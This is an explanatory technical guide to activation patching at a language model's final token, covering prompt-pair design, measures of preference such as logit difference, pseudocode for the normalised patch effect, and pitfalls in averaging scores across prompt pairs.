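# Activation patching at the final token: computing the normalised patch effect and interpreting recovery of the clean-run preference

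## What is copied, and why the last token matters

Activation patching is a technique for finding which of a language model's internal states affect its output. A researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves some of the numbers it computes along the way, then runs it on a second prompt and overwrites the corresponding numbers with the saved ones. If the answer changes, the overwritten state has a causal influence on it. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reconstruct the algorithms inside trained neural networks. It gives more control than ablation, which sets a state to zero. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in". Zeroing a state removes everything it held, including that the text is English, that it concerns a location, and that the landmark is the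 Colosseum. Copying in the same state from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark.

One form of the technique copies only the vector at the last token of the prompt from the first run into the second, at a layer the researcher chooses. The resulting score is 0 if the copy leaves the second run's preference unchanged and 1 if it fully restores the first run's preference.

### From tokens to logits

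Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is 768 entries long in GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model that much of this research has studied. A stack of blocks then revises the vectors: 12 blocks in GPT-2 small, 42 in Google's Gemma-2-9B-it. The revision is always an addition. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out, each block contains an attention layer and a feed-forward network, and each of these takes in the current vector, computes an update and adds it on:

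x(ℓ, i) = x(ℓ−1, i) + a(ℓ, i) + m(ℓ, i)

Here x(ℓ, i) is the residual stream at position i and layer ℓ, which is the running total after block ℓ has added its output. That output consists of the attention update a(ℓ, i) and the feed-forward update m(ℓ, i). Layer 0 is the token's embedding, before any block has run. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the residual stream as the only channel between components, across layers and positions. Overwriting x(ℓ, i) therefore replaces everything the first ℓ blocks have computed at position i.

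The feed-forward network works on each position separately, so only attention can move information from one token to another. An attention layer consists of several heads. At every position a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position i with the keys at position i and all earlier positions, converts the matches into weights w(i, j) that sum to 1, and adds up the values in those proportions:

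head output at i = Σ w(i, j) · v(j), summed over all j ≤ i

A learned matrix then maps this sum back to the size of the residual stream, and the model adds the result to the stream, as *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes. The restriction j ≤ i is important because it means a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

When the last block, L, has finished, the model rescales the vector at the final position n and compares it with a learned vector u(t) for every token t in its vocabulary:

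logit(t) = u(t) · norm(x(L, n))

The logits are raw scores for the next token, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. The formula uses only the last position. If a word in the middle of the prompt influences the answer, attention in some block must carry that influence to the final position.

*Attribution Patching*, by Nanda, shows this happening in GPT-2 small. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which calls for "Mary"; in the corrupted prompt Mary does the giving, and the answer is "John". Nanda copied the clean residual stream into the corrupted run at one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, the copy restored "Mary" only at the second mention of the giver, the one word that differs between the prompts. Around the eighth and ninth of the twelve blocks, the effect moved from that word to the final token without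 appearing at any token in between. Nanda notes that only the differing word can matter before the first block and only the final token can matter after the last, so the experiment's contribution was to find the layers where the effect moves.

### One choice, three runs

A decision between two digits is a convenient example. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B-it a game in which it must pick 1, 2 or 3, receives that many points, and has the goal of maximising points. An added clause can attach a feeling to one option. Without such a clause, the model went for the most points. When the clause attached pain to option 3, the model almost never chose it.

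Suppose one prompt attaches intense pain to option 3, and the model answers "2". A second prompt differs only in replacing the pain with intense pleasure, and the model answers "3". The first is the clean prompt and the second is the corrupted one. "Corrupted" is a conventional label and doesn't mean the prompt is faulty. The prompt only has to produce the other choice. The experiment has three runs, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, call clean, corrupted and patched. The margins in the last column are invented for illustration.

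| Run | Clause about option 3 | Vector written in | Logit of "2" minus logit of "3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | pain | none (the run saves its final-token vector at layer ℓ) | +3 |
| Corrupted | pleasure | none | −2 |
| Patched | pleasure | the clean final-token vector at layer ℓ | +1 |

The patched run is identical to the corrupted run up to layer ℓ, where the researcher replaces the final token's vector with the one from the clean run. The model then computes as usual. Earlier positions cannot attend to the final token, so their vectors stay the same as in the corrupted run at every layer. The final position still attends to them. In each block after ℓ, it forms its query from a stream that now contains the clean vector, but the earlier positions' keys and values come from the corrupted prompt, which contains a promise of pleasure. The word "pain" does not appear in the patched run's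 input, so any information about it must come from the copied vector, and the later blocks may add evidence for the opposite choice.

This makes the final token a natural but odd place to patch. At a late layer, we should expect the patch to succeed, because the model computes the logits from the copied vector with little further processing. At an early layer, attention may not yet have moved information about the clause to the final position, in which case the copied vector holds little that the corrupted run lacked.

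The difference in the last column is the preference margin, and "preference" means that subtraction and nothing more. A single logit has no meaning by itself, since adding the same constant to all of them leaves the probabilities as they were. The difference between two logits is meaningful, because under softmax

P("2") / P("3") = exp(logit of "2" − logit of "3")

A margin of +3 makes "2" about twenty times as probable as "3", and a margin of −2 makes "3" about seven times as probable as "2". These probabilities don't imply that the model wants option 2 or that the pain in the prompt matters to it. Bianco and Shiller, who are interested in the task because of the debate about AI welfare, also say that their measurements can't determine whether a model is conscious or has moral status.

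### Decodable is not the same as used

An easier way to study the final token's vector is to train a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts some property of the prompt from the model's activations. If a probe can distinguish pain prompts from pleasure prompts using x(ℓ, n), the distinction is decodable at layer ℓ, but the model doesn't necessarily use it. The probe may depend on another feature that correlates with the property, and even if it has found the property itself, later layers may never use it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out.

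Bianco and Shiller's results show how much a probe's accuracy can differ from a vector's effect on the model's choice. At the final token, a linear probe separated pain from pleasure perfectly after the first block. They fitted and scored each probe on the same prompts, which inflates its accuracy, because a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups when the vectors have more dimensions than there are prompts. They then replaced the final token's vector after the sixteenth block with the average vector for pain prompts or for pleasure prompts, and the margin between "2" and "3" stayed at 1.25. Anyone who had taken the perfect probe as a sign that the vector was steering the choice would have predicted a change. Still, this is weaker evidence of disuse than it may seem, because an average over many prompts is not the state of any actual run, and attention could copy information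 from the clause again in the 26 remaining blocks.

Other work has separated the two more cleanly. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) erased one linguistic property at a time from a model's vectors and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. It reports practically no correlation between how well a probe could decode a property and how much erasing it hurt the model's predictions. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) identified, in the small model Llama-3.2-1B, the internal features that only the probe depended on and those that only the output depended on. Removing the probe-only features changed the model's top prediction in 0% of cases, while removing the output-only features changed it in 100% and hardly moved the probe's score. The same gap appears at the position that final-token patching overwrites. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took the last residual-stream vector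 before the model begins its answer and ranked its features twice, by their weight in a probe and by how strongly the margin between "True" and "False" responded to them. Many features with a large weight in the probe were mere readouts.

Probes take little compute, and researchers commonly use them to shortlist layers worth intervening on, as *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes. Testing for a causal effect still requires an intervention, in which researchers keep the prompt fixed, change the vector, and see whether the choice changes.

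### Origins and names

The reasoning comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. A drug may act on an illness directly and also cause headaches, for which patients take aspirin. If the aspirin affects the illness too, it is a mediator. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated neurons and attention heads as mediators. They kept the prompt "The nurse said that", set a neuron to the value it would have had if the prompt had mentioned a man, and measured the shift in the odds of "he" against "she". They noted that both outcomes can be observed for the same sentence in a model, but not for the same patient in a drug trial. In the same year Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, introduced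 the interchange intervention, which replaces a whole vector with its counterpart from another input and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesised algorithm predicts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used three runs in a method they called causal tracing, in which they added random noise to the subject of a factual prompt and restored one vector at a time. They called the strong effect at the last token in late layers "unsurprising". Their new finding was an earlier site, at the last token of the subject, where restoring a single vector recovered on average 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points of probability that the right answer had lost to the noise. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, then identified 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like the one about John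 and Mary. They measured the effect of each intervention by the difference between the logits of the two names, the same kind of measure as "2" minus "3".

Activation patching has several names because it has several origins. Heimersheim and Nanda list interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis, and Zhang and Nanda add representation denoising. These terms overlap but are not synonyms. "Causal tracing" can mean either the version with random noise or any copying from a clean run into a corrupted one, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise against the term. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still uses it for the noise version, with recovery on a scale from 0 to 100%. Copying from clean to corrupted, as in the table above, is also called denoising, and it tests whether the copied vector is enough to restore the clean preference.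 Resample ablation, or noising, copies from corrupted to clean and tests whether the preference depends on the clean vector. Attribution patching is a different method that uses gradients to estimate the effects of many patches at once. Nanda, who introduced it, found the estimate poor for patches as large as a whole residual-stream vector.

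## Choosing the prompt pair and the measure of preference

A patch can only reveal states that differ between the clean run and the corrupted run. If both prompts supply the same fact, the vectors that hold it are similar in both runs, and copying one over the other changes little. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden but misses the components that make the answer a country, which the model also needs.

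They also list corruptions of the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", whose correct completion is "Mary". Each corruption reveals a different property.

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What has changed | What a patch can trace |
|---|---|---|
| John and Alice … John | one name | where the model represents the names |
| John and Mary … Mary | the giver | the recipient's name and position |
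| Mary and John … Mary | the two names trade places throughout | the recipient's name, but not the position, which stays second |
| John and Mary … Alice | no name occurs twice | features specific to this sentence pattern, such as the repeated name |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | every name | all the components involved in the task |

The choice of which names to change can strongly affect which components patching detects. GPT-2 small has three "name mover" attention heads, which copy the recipient's name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second mention of the giver, patching one head at a time detected at most one of the three. When they changed the names in the opening clause instead, almost every variant of the method detected all three.

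### What each change traces in the "2 or 3" game

The same exercise works for the game in which pain deters the model from option 3. Each digit in that game is both an option's label and the number of points the option gives. To change a label without changing the points, a researcher has to rewrite the options with letters, for example "A: 2 points" and "B: 3 points and pain". The answers below are the ones each pair is designed to produce.

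| Change to the clean prompt | Answers (clean, corrupted) | What a patch can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure replaces pain on option 3 | "2", "3" | the kind of feeling, and whatever the model computes from it |
| The pain moves from option 3 to option 2 | "2", "3" | which option carries the pain; both prompts mention pain |
| The letters trade places, the outcomes stay in order | "A", "B" | which letter belongs to the favoured outcome |
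| The outcomes trade places, the letters stay in order | "A", "B" | the letter and the list position of the favoured outcome |

In the last two rows, the model favours two points without pain in both prompts. A successful patch would show where the model represents the letter it is about to produce, and would reveal nothing about pain. Studying how models represent answer letters can still be worthwhile. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) patched the final token between two versions of a multiple-choice question that differed only in the position of the correct answer, to learn how models produce answer letters. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also includes counterfactual prompts with different answer symbols or a different answer order.

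The distinction matters most at the final token. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained probes to identify the winning option in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, then reassigned the letters while leaving the answers in order. At the line break after the last option, the probes could still identify the winning content but not its new letter. In late layers close to the point of answering, they could identify the letter but not the content. Patching the directions that the probes used had almost no effect at the line break or at the word "Answer", but a large effect at the opening bracket that ended the prompt.

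A late vector at the final token may therefore contain little more than "say A". This also complicates the pair in the first row, since swapping pain for pleasure changes both the reason for the answer and the answer letter. One remedy is to take the clean vector from a prompt with the letters reversed, so that a vector carrying the favoured outcome leads to a different answer from one carrying only a letter.

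### Requirements for a usable pair

Both prompts should end in the same token, which a shared closing instruction ensures. Otherwise the copied vector differs from the one it replaces before the first block has run, and the patch restores part of the prompt along with anything the model has computed. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), the prompts "Rome is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of" are followed by the same request to respond with one of six listed answers, five countries and "unknown". This request also makes the answer the next token.

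The two prompts should preferably have the same number of tokens. Experiments that patch many positions need this to match each token with its counterpart, so *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) excludes pairs whose token counts differ. Final-token patching needs only the last tokens to match, and these can be found by counting from the end. But GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, so a vector copied from position 60 to position 61 carries information about the wrong position. Small edits to a prompt can cause this mismatch. For example, Bianco and Shiller graded pain in words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating", and "mild pain" is shorter than "extremely mild pain". The only safe test is to check the tokeniser's output, since even "pain" and "pleasure" may have different numbers of tokens in some models.

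The two prompts must also produce different preferences, which the researcher has to check in the model being studied. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) examines how models count letters, using pairs such as "The number of a's in apple is" and "The number of p's in apple is". The models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, so many pairs contained no correct preference to restore. The researchers kept a pair only if the clean run favoured the right count and its margin exceeded the corrupted run's by more than 0.5. Under that rule, both runs can still prefer the same answer, for example with margins of 2.0 and 1.2. Wiegreffe and colleagues were stricter, requiring that the model answer both prompts correctly and that the correct answers differ.

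Filtering prompt pairs can make patching results less representative. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) told models to answer exam questions as, say, a "good student" or an "Asian student", with one token distinguishing each persona. They patched only on questions that one persona answered correctly and the other incorrectly. On average, though, negative personas lowered the probability of the correct answer by only 0.0027 compared with positive ones. The models probably had almost no preference between the top answers on the questions that flipped, so the patching results describe those questions and may not describe how a persona usually affects the model. A paper that filters its pairs should report how many it discarded.

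Labels and order need balancing because models favour some of them regardless of content. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports that Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered "A" under all four orders of the options when asked what type of energy a radiator gives off. When "heat" was not option A, A still received between 0.56 and 0.68 of the probability given to the four letters. If such a bias added the same amount to the margin in both runs, it would cancel in the gap. It can still skew the sample, because it keeps some pairs from changing their answer, and the filter then removes mostly pairs with one particular arrangement.

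Wiegreffe and colleagues tested each question in 12 versions, combining four positions for the correct answer with three sets of symbols (A/B/C/D, Q/Z/R/X and 1/2/3/4). *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) adds three permutations of letters and order to the original and varies the label punctuation and the words that introduce the answer.

The wording of the prompts also needs to be controlled. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, asked models whether an action was acceptable, either under a social rule or in view of its consequences, and balanced permissive and prohibitive judgments across the two framings. A classifier that used only word frequencies told the framings apart perfectly on the original templates but fell to chance on new phrasings. A probe on the model's activations fell from 100% to 59%. Similarly, if every prompt pair swaps "pain" for "pleasure", the experiment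 can't distinguish a response to the meaning from a response to the words themselves.

The two prompts should still be similar, and several pairs that each change one thing work better than one pair that changes many things at once. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploration and broad ones for confirming that a proposed circuit is complete. Another reason to keep the prompts similar is a finding by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, cited in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), that patching estimates contain interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the clean and the patched activations.

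### Replacing words or adding noise

The designs above all use token replacement, which swaps the important word or phrase for a related one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". The main alternative is to keep the prompt and add random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the important tokens, as Meng and colleagues did in their causal tracing work. This method needs no matching prompt and never changes the prompt's length, but it doesn't supply a competing answer, so a researcher who wants a preference margin must take one from elsewhere.

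In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared replacing words in the prompt with adding noise that had three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. For factual recall, they assembled 145 pairs of prompts for GPT-2 XL and restored the outputs of five neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time, at the last token of the subject. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, which was barely noticeable with replaced words. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, replacing words gave the sharper picture.

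The methods also disagreed about which attention heads matter for the sentence about John and Mary. Zhang and Nanda patched one head at a time over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they used probability as the measure, replacement detected one of the three name movers and three of the four heads that steer them away from the repeated name. Noise detected none of the name movers and two of the four steering heads.

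Zhang and Nanda argue that noise gives the model inputs unlike those it normally handles, which breaks mechanisms as well as removing information. On clean prompts, the name mover heads put 0.58 of their attention on the recipient's name. Word replacement kept this pattern but swapped the names, whereas noise split the attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the four steering heads then recovered the whole logit difference after replacement (1.04 on the normalised scale) but only 0.49 after noise. They call this evidence tentative, and it comes from one task in a small model.

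In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to switch from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. They corrupted the phrase with either noise or common English words, then restored the clean vector at the last position. At layers 7, 15 and 31, the two methods agreed within about 3 percentage points. At layer 3, recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with English words. Kulumba and colleagues attribute this gap to noise leaving meaningless vectors at the earlier positions, which heads in layers 4 to 7 still have to read. In a separate check, the model produced degenerate text under noise, such as repeated characters and HTML tags, in 6 of 10 cases.

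So noise hid an early effect here, whereas in GPT-2 XL it had enlarged one. The 47% needs some caution because the Latin phrase ended the prompt. The corruption therefore changed the final token too, and part of the early recovery may come from restoring that token.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) still uses noise at the same strength and averages over ten random draws, which reduces the randomness but doesn't make the inputs less unusual. In vision-language research, *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) instead uses pairs of images that differ in one property. Matched pairs are the better default for final-token patching, where later layers still attend to the corrupted prompt after the patch. They make the corrupted run natural, but the patched run may still be unnatural. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention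 push a network's states away from those it normally produces, and that this is sometimes harmful.

### Five ways to measure the preference

After choosing the prompts, the researcher needs to turn the model's output into a number. One option is the preference margin, or logit difference, z("2") − z("3"), where z(t) is the logit of token t. This equals the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. Datta and colleagues point out that it is also a difference in cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models.

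| Measure | What changes it | Where it is insensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, z("2") − z("3") | support for "2" relative to "3" | changes that affect both answers equally, or only a third answer |
| Log-probability of "2" | support for "2" relative to every other token | when "2" is already close to certain |
| Probability of "2" | the same, on an exponential scale | when "2" is very unlikely or close to certain |
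| Accuracy | whether "2" ranks first | everywhere except at the point where the top answer changes |
| KL divergence from the clean run | any change among tokens with substantial probability | changes among improbable tokens |

Suppose that only "2" and "3" are plausible, and that a patch adds 2 to the margin. If the margin rises from −1 to +1, the probability of "2" goes from 27% to 73%. If it rises from −6 to −4, the probability goes from 0.2% to 1.8%, and from +4 to +6, it goes from 98.2% to 99.8%. A plot of probabilities would therefore show one large effect and two negligible ones, although the patch changes the margin by the same amount each time. This problem arises in Shi's data, where the model gave "acceptable" a probability below 0.1 on 59% of the examples. In that range, shifts in probability are tiny but shifts in logits remain measurable.

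Heimersheim and Nanda plotted several measures for a single experiment on the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of" in GPT-2 medium. The rank of the correct answer jumped around layer 15 and hardly moved elsewhere. Around layer 17, the logit difference rose modestly while the probability jumped, and the log-probability levelled off afterwards. The choice of measure can therefore change which layer appears important.

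Probability can also hide patches that push the model away from the clean answer. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. One head known to reduce the model's preference for the correct name changed the probability by −0.022, which was too small to meet their threshold, but they could detect the head using the logit difference.

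Researchers usually choose the logit difference, mainly because it is continuous, has no floor or ceiling, and is roughly linear in the residual stream, apart from the final normalisation. It also cancels influences that the two answers share. For example, a component that makes the model answer with a digit raises the logits of "2" and "3" equally, so the log-probability of "2" goes up but the logit difference doesn't change. However, the difference can also rise because the logit of "3" has fallen, which can happen when a patch damages the model, so the separate logits are worth recording. In the game, the difference also omits option 1, so it won't show whether a patch has made "1" the top answer. For questions with several options, Datta and colleagues subtract the mean logit of the two strongest wrong answers from the logit of the right one.

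Probabilities are useful as a second measure. Wiegreffe and colleagues report them alongside logits because only probabilities show whether the answer letters have risen above the rest of the vocabulary. Probabilities are also easier to compare between models whose logits have different scales. *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds the difference between two answers' probabilities for tasks where logits may mislead.

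KL divergence suits a broader question, namely whether the patch has restored the clean run's whole output distribution:

KL = Σ P_clean(t) · log [P_clean(t) / P_patched(t)], summed over all t

KL divergence is zero when the distributions match. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) shows that, for small changes, it is approximately half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. Large logit changes among improbable tokens therefore barely affect it. But a change in formatting, such as a line break before the digit, does affect it, even if the model chooses the same answer. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures, which takes little compute compared with running the model, and they trust the logit difference most where the measures disagree. The choice of measure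 can also change the normalised score computed from the same three runs.

### Answers with several spellings or several tokens

A tokeniser may have separate tokens for "2", "2" with a space before it, and "2" after a line break. Using just one of them can miss a preference that the model expresses through another. Bianco and Shiller combine the spellings by log-sum-exp:

z_pooled("2") = log Σ exp z(s), summed over the spellings s of "2"

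The pooled logit is the logit that a single token would need to have the spellings' combined probability. The difference between two answers' pooled logits is therefore the log of the ratio of their total probabilities. Shi pools "Acceptable", "acceptable", "Yes" and "yes" in the same way and compares them with their opposites.

Unlike the pooled logit, the mean logit can change a lot when an unlikely spelling becomes even less likely. For example, three spellings with logits of 5, 4 and 1 have a pooled logit of 5.33 and a mean of 3.33. If the lowest logit drops to −5, the pooled logit only falls to 5.31, but the mean falls to 1.33, although the probability of the answer has hardly changed. Kulumba and colleagues averaged logits over sets of French and English words. That is defensible for measuring a broad tendency towards a language, but it would be a poor way to score a choice between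 two digits.

Preferences between longer answers are harder to measure because the final token's logits cover only the next token. If the possible answers are "Option 2" and "Option 3", both begin with "Option", so these logits don't show which one the model prefers. The easiest solution is to add the shared beginning to both prompts, so that the answers differ at the next token. *Trust, but Don't Verify* does this for numerical estimates by inserting the tag that opens the answer. It then scores the expected first digit, Σ d · P(d) for d from 0 to 9. This gives a single number, but the measure is crude because 19 and 190 have the same first digit, and a rise from 99 to 100 lowers the first digit from 9 to 1.

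Alternatively, the researcher can score each complete answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it:

log P(answer) = Σ log P(t_k | prompt, t_1, …, t_(k−1))

The difference between two such sums can replace the logit difference, but it tests something slightly different. The later tokens of the answer occupy new positions, where attention can read the corrupted prompt directly at every layer, including those below the patch. A vector that fully determines the first token may therefore have less control over the third.

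For long responses, *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) keeps the response text fixed, aligns the runs by position in that text, and measures how much of the KL divergence a patch removes. Patching two groups of influential tokens together removed 16.2% of the divergence in Gemma-4-E4B-it and 19.3% in a distilled DeepSeek model.

A one-token score also may not match the answer the model goes on to write. Wong and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the model's full response often gave a different answer from the one with the most probable first token. Letting the model finish its answer in the clean and corrupted runs would reveal such a mismatch and takes little compute. If the model reasons before it answers, the prompt for the patching experiment has to include that reasoning, so that the final token comes immediately before the choice.

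## From three runs to one score

Once a researcher has chosen the prompt pair and the measure of preference, the experiment takes only a few lines of code.

### The procedure

1. Run the model on the clean prompt. Save the residual stream at the last position for every layer, and read the clean margin from the logits at that position.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and read the corrupted margin.
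3. Run the corrupted prompt again. When the model reaches layer ℓ, overwrite the vector at the last position with the clean vector saved from the same layer, and let the model finish.
4. Read the patched margin, subtracting the same two logits in the same order as before.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every layer, overwriting one layer at a time, and convert each patched margin into a score.

In pseudocode, for the game in which the clean answer is "2" and the corrupted answer is "3":

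```
i = length(clean_tokens) - 1         # last position, counting from 0
j = length(corrupted_tokens) - 1

logits, saved = run(clean_tokens, save_stream=True)
m_clean = logits[i]["2"] - logits[i]["3"]

logits = run(corrupted_tokens)
m_corrupted = logits[j]["2"] - logits[j]["3"]

for layer in 0 ... L:
    logits = run(corrupted_tokens,
                 overwrite stream[layer][j] with saved[layer][i])
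    m_patched[layer] = logits[j]["2"] - logits[j]["3"]
    score[layer] = (m_patched[layer] - m_corrupted)
                   / (m_clean - m_corrupted)
```

A model with L blocks needs L + 3 runs per prompt pair, which is 45 for Gemma-2-9B-it. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* uses less compute by patching only every fifth layer plus the second-to-last. To overwrite an activation, the code uses a hook, a function that runs when the model computes that activation and can return an edited copy. The code has to remove each hook before the next run, since a leftover hook would patch two layers at once. It should also store the three raw margins, because they can't be reconstructed from the score.

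### Before or after the block

Software packages number layers differently. TransformerLens, an open-source interpretability library, counts blocks from 0 and calls the stream before a block `resid_pre` and the stream after it `resid_post`. Its *Exploratory Analysis Demo* notes that the stream after one block is the same as the stream before the next. If layer ℓ means the stream after ℓ blocks, with layer 0 as the embedding, then `resid_pre` at block k is layer k and `resid_post` at block k is layer k + 1.

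The demo sweeps `resid_pre` over the 12 blocks of GPT-2 small, so it covers layers 0 to 11 and leaves out the output of the last block. A sweep over `resid_post` would cover layers 1 to 12 and leave out the embedding. A third point, `resid_mid`, lies between the attention layer and the feed-forward network. An effect "at layer 20" in two papers may therefore refer to vectors a whole block apart, which matters if the effect appears within one or two blocks.

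### Finding the last position

The last position has the same index in both runs only if the prompts have the same number of tokens. Otherwise, the code needs two indices, as in the pseudocode. The ready-made function in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/patching.py* (2025) uses one index for both runs, so it is only suitable for prompts of equal length.

Finding the final token is harder when many prompts run in one batch, because the software has to pad the shorter ones. With padding on the left, every prompt ends in the last column, so index −1 selects its final token. The library must also correct the position numbers and keep attention away from the padding, as TransformerLens does. With padding on the right, the last column may hold padding, and the final token's index differs between prompts. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a library for studying reward models, computes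 this index by summing the prompt's attention mask, which has ones for real tokens and zeros for padding, and subtracting 1.

The same library's patching function follows a rule that is reasonable for other experiments but can fail here. When two sequences differ in length, it copies activations at the positions that both have, counting from the start. If the clean prompt has 61 tokens and the corrupted prompt has 60, the function never copies the clean prompt's last vector. The corrupted prompt's last position instead receives the vector from the clean prompt's second-to-last token.

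To patch positions in the middle of a prompt, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues match the section markers of the two prompts and interpolate between them (*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, 2026).

### The formula

The normalised patch effect at layer ℓ is

score(ℓ) = [m_patched(ℓ) − m_corrupted] / [m_clean − m_corrupted]

where m is the preference margin. The numerator is the change that the patch causes, and the denominator is the gap between the two unpatched runs. Suppose the clean margin is +3, the corrupted margin is −1 and the patched margin is +2. The patch has raised the margin by 3 out of a gap of 4:

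(2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3 / 4 = 0.75

An easy mistake is to score the corrupted run by its own preferred answer, "3" minus "2", which turns −1 into +1. The same patch would then score (2 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 0.5.

The model's choice flips when the margin crosses 0, which in this example is at a score of (0 + 1) / 4 = 0.25. A patch that scores 0.3 changes the answer from "3" to "2" but restores less than a third of the gap. The threshold depends on where 0 falls between the clean and corrupted margins. With a clean margin of +1 and a corrupted margin of −3, the gap is again 4, but the answer flips only at 0.75. The answer can therefore flip well before full recovery, or stay the same even when the patch has restored most of the gap.

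The score also depends on the measure. If "2" and "3" are the only possible answers, margins of +3, −1 and +2 give "2" probabilities of 0.953, 0.269 and 0.881. The score becomes

(0.881 − 0.269) / (0.953 − 0.269) ≈ 0.895

The three runs are the same, but recovery has risen from 75% to almost 90% because the last unit of margin, from +2 to +3, adds only 7 percentage points of probability. This compression is one reason Datta and colleagues normalise the logit difference and keep probabilities for other purposes. They found that logits give a more stable restoration score.

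### Averaging over prompt pairs

A result from one pair may not hold for others, so researchers average over many pairs, in one of two ways. For pair i, let c(i) be the change the patch causes and g(i) the gap.

mean of ratios = average of c(i) / g(i)

ratio of means = (average of c) / (average of g)

The mean of the individual scores and the ratio of means can have opposite signs. Suppose the first pair has a gap of 4 and a change of +3, and the second has a gap of 0.2 and a change of −0.4. The individual scores are 0.75 and −2, so their mean is −0.625. The ratio of means is 2.6 / 4.2, or about 0.62. The patch appears to push the model away from the clean preference under the first average, but to restore most of that preference under the second.

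The ratio of means is an average of the individual scores, weighted by their gaps, so the first pair here gets 95% of the weight. It measures how much of the total gap the patch closes. A reader might instead want to know what happens in a typical pair, which the mean of ratios is meant to describe, but it does so badly when a few pairs have tiny gaps.

Both ways of averaging are in use. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) patches between two models at the point where they say whether they have become "safer" or "riskier". It averages the individual scores over 500 combinations of prompt template and model pair, in both directions. TransformerLens instead divides the average change by the average gap.

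The choice hardly matters in the TransformerLens demo because the gaps are all similar, between 6.5 and 8.4, so the two averages nearly agree. The eight prompts are four sentences about two people, each in two versions with the names reversed, and each version is the corrupted prompt for the other. The margins vary more, from 1.7 to 5.8, partly because GPT-2 small is biased towards some names regardless of the sentence. A bias towards "Martin" raises the margin in one version and lowers it in the other, so it cancels in the gap.

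For a single summary figure, the ratio of means is the safer default. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, a guide for psychologists and neuroscientists, uses it as the natural estimate of a ratio and warns that averaging individual ratios needs special assumptions, in particular that the numerator varies more where the denominator is larger. If random influences move the margin by about half a logit regardless of the gap, this assumption fails, and the pairs with the smallest gaps dominate the average.

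Plotting each pair's change against its gap also helps. If the patch restores a constant fraction of the gap, the points lie near a line through the origin, and one score summarises them well. But if the patch adds 0.5 to every margin, perhaps because the copied vector slightly favours the token "2" in any context, a pair with a gap of 5 scores 0.1 and a pair with a gap of 1 scores 0.5. Neither average shows that the effect does not depend on the gap. Franz makes the general point that a ratio summarises a relationship properly only if the line through the data has an intercept of zero.

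### Small gaps

When the gap approaches zero, the score can take almost any value. Franz explains that collecting more pairs may not help, because the ratio has no expected value or variance if the denominator is normally distributed. If the numerator and denominator are independent normal variables with mean zero, the ratio follows the Cauchy distribution, and the average of a thousand such ratios is no more informative than one of them.

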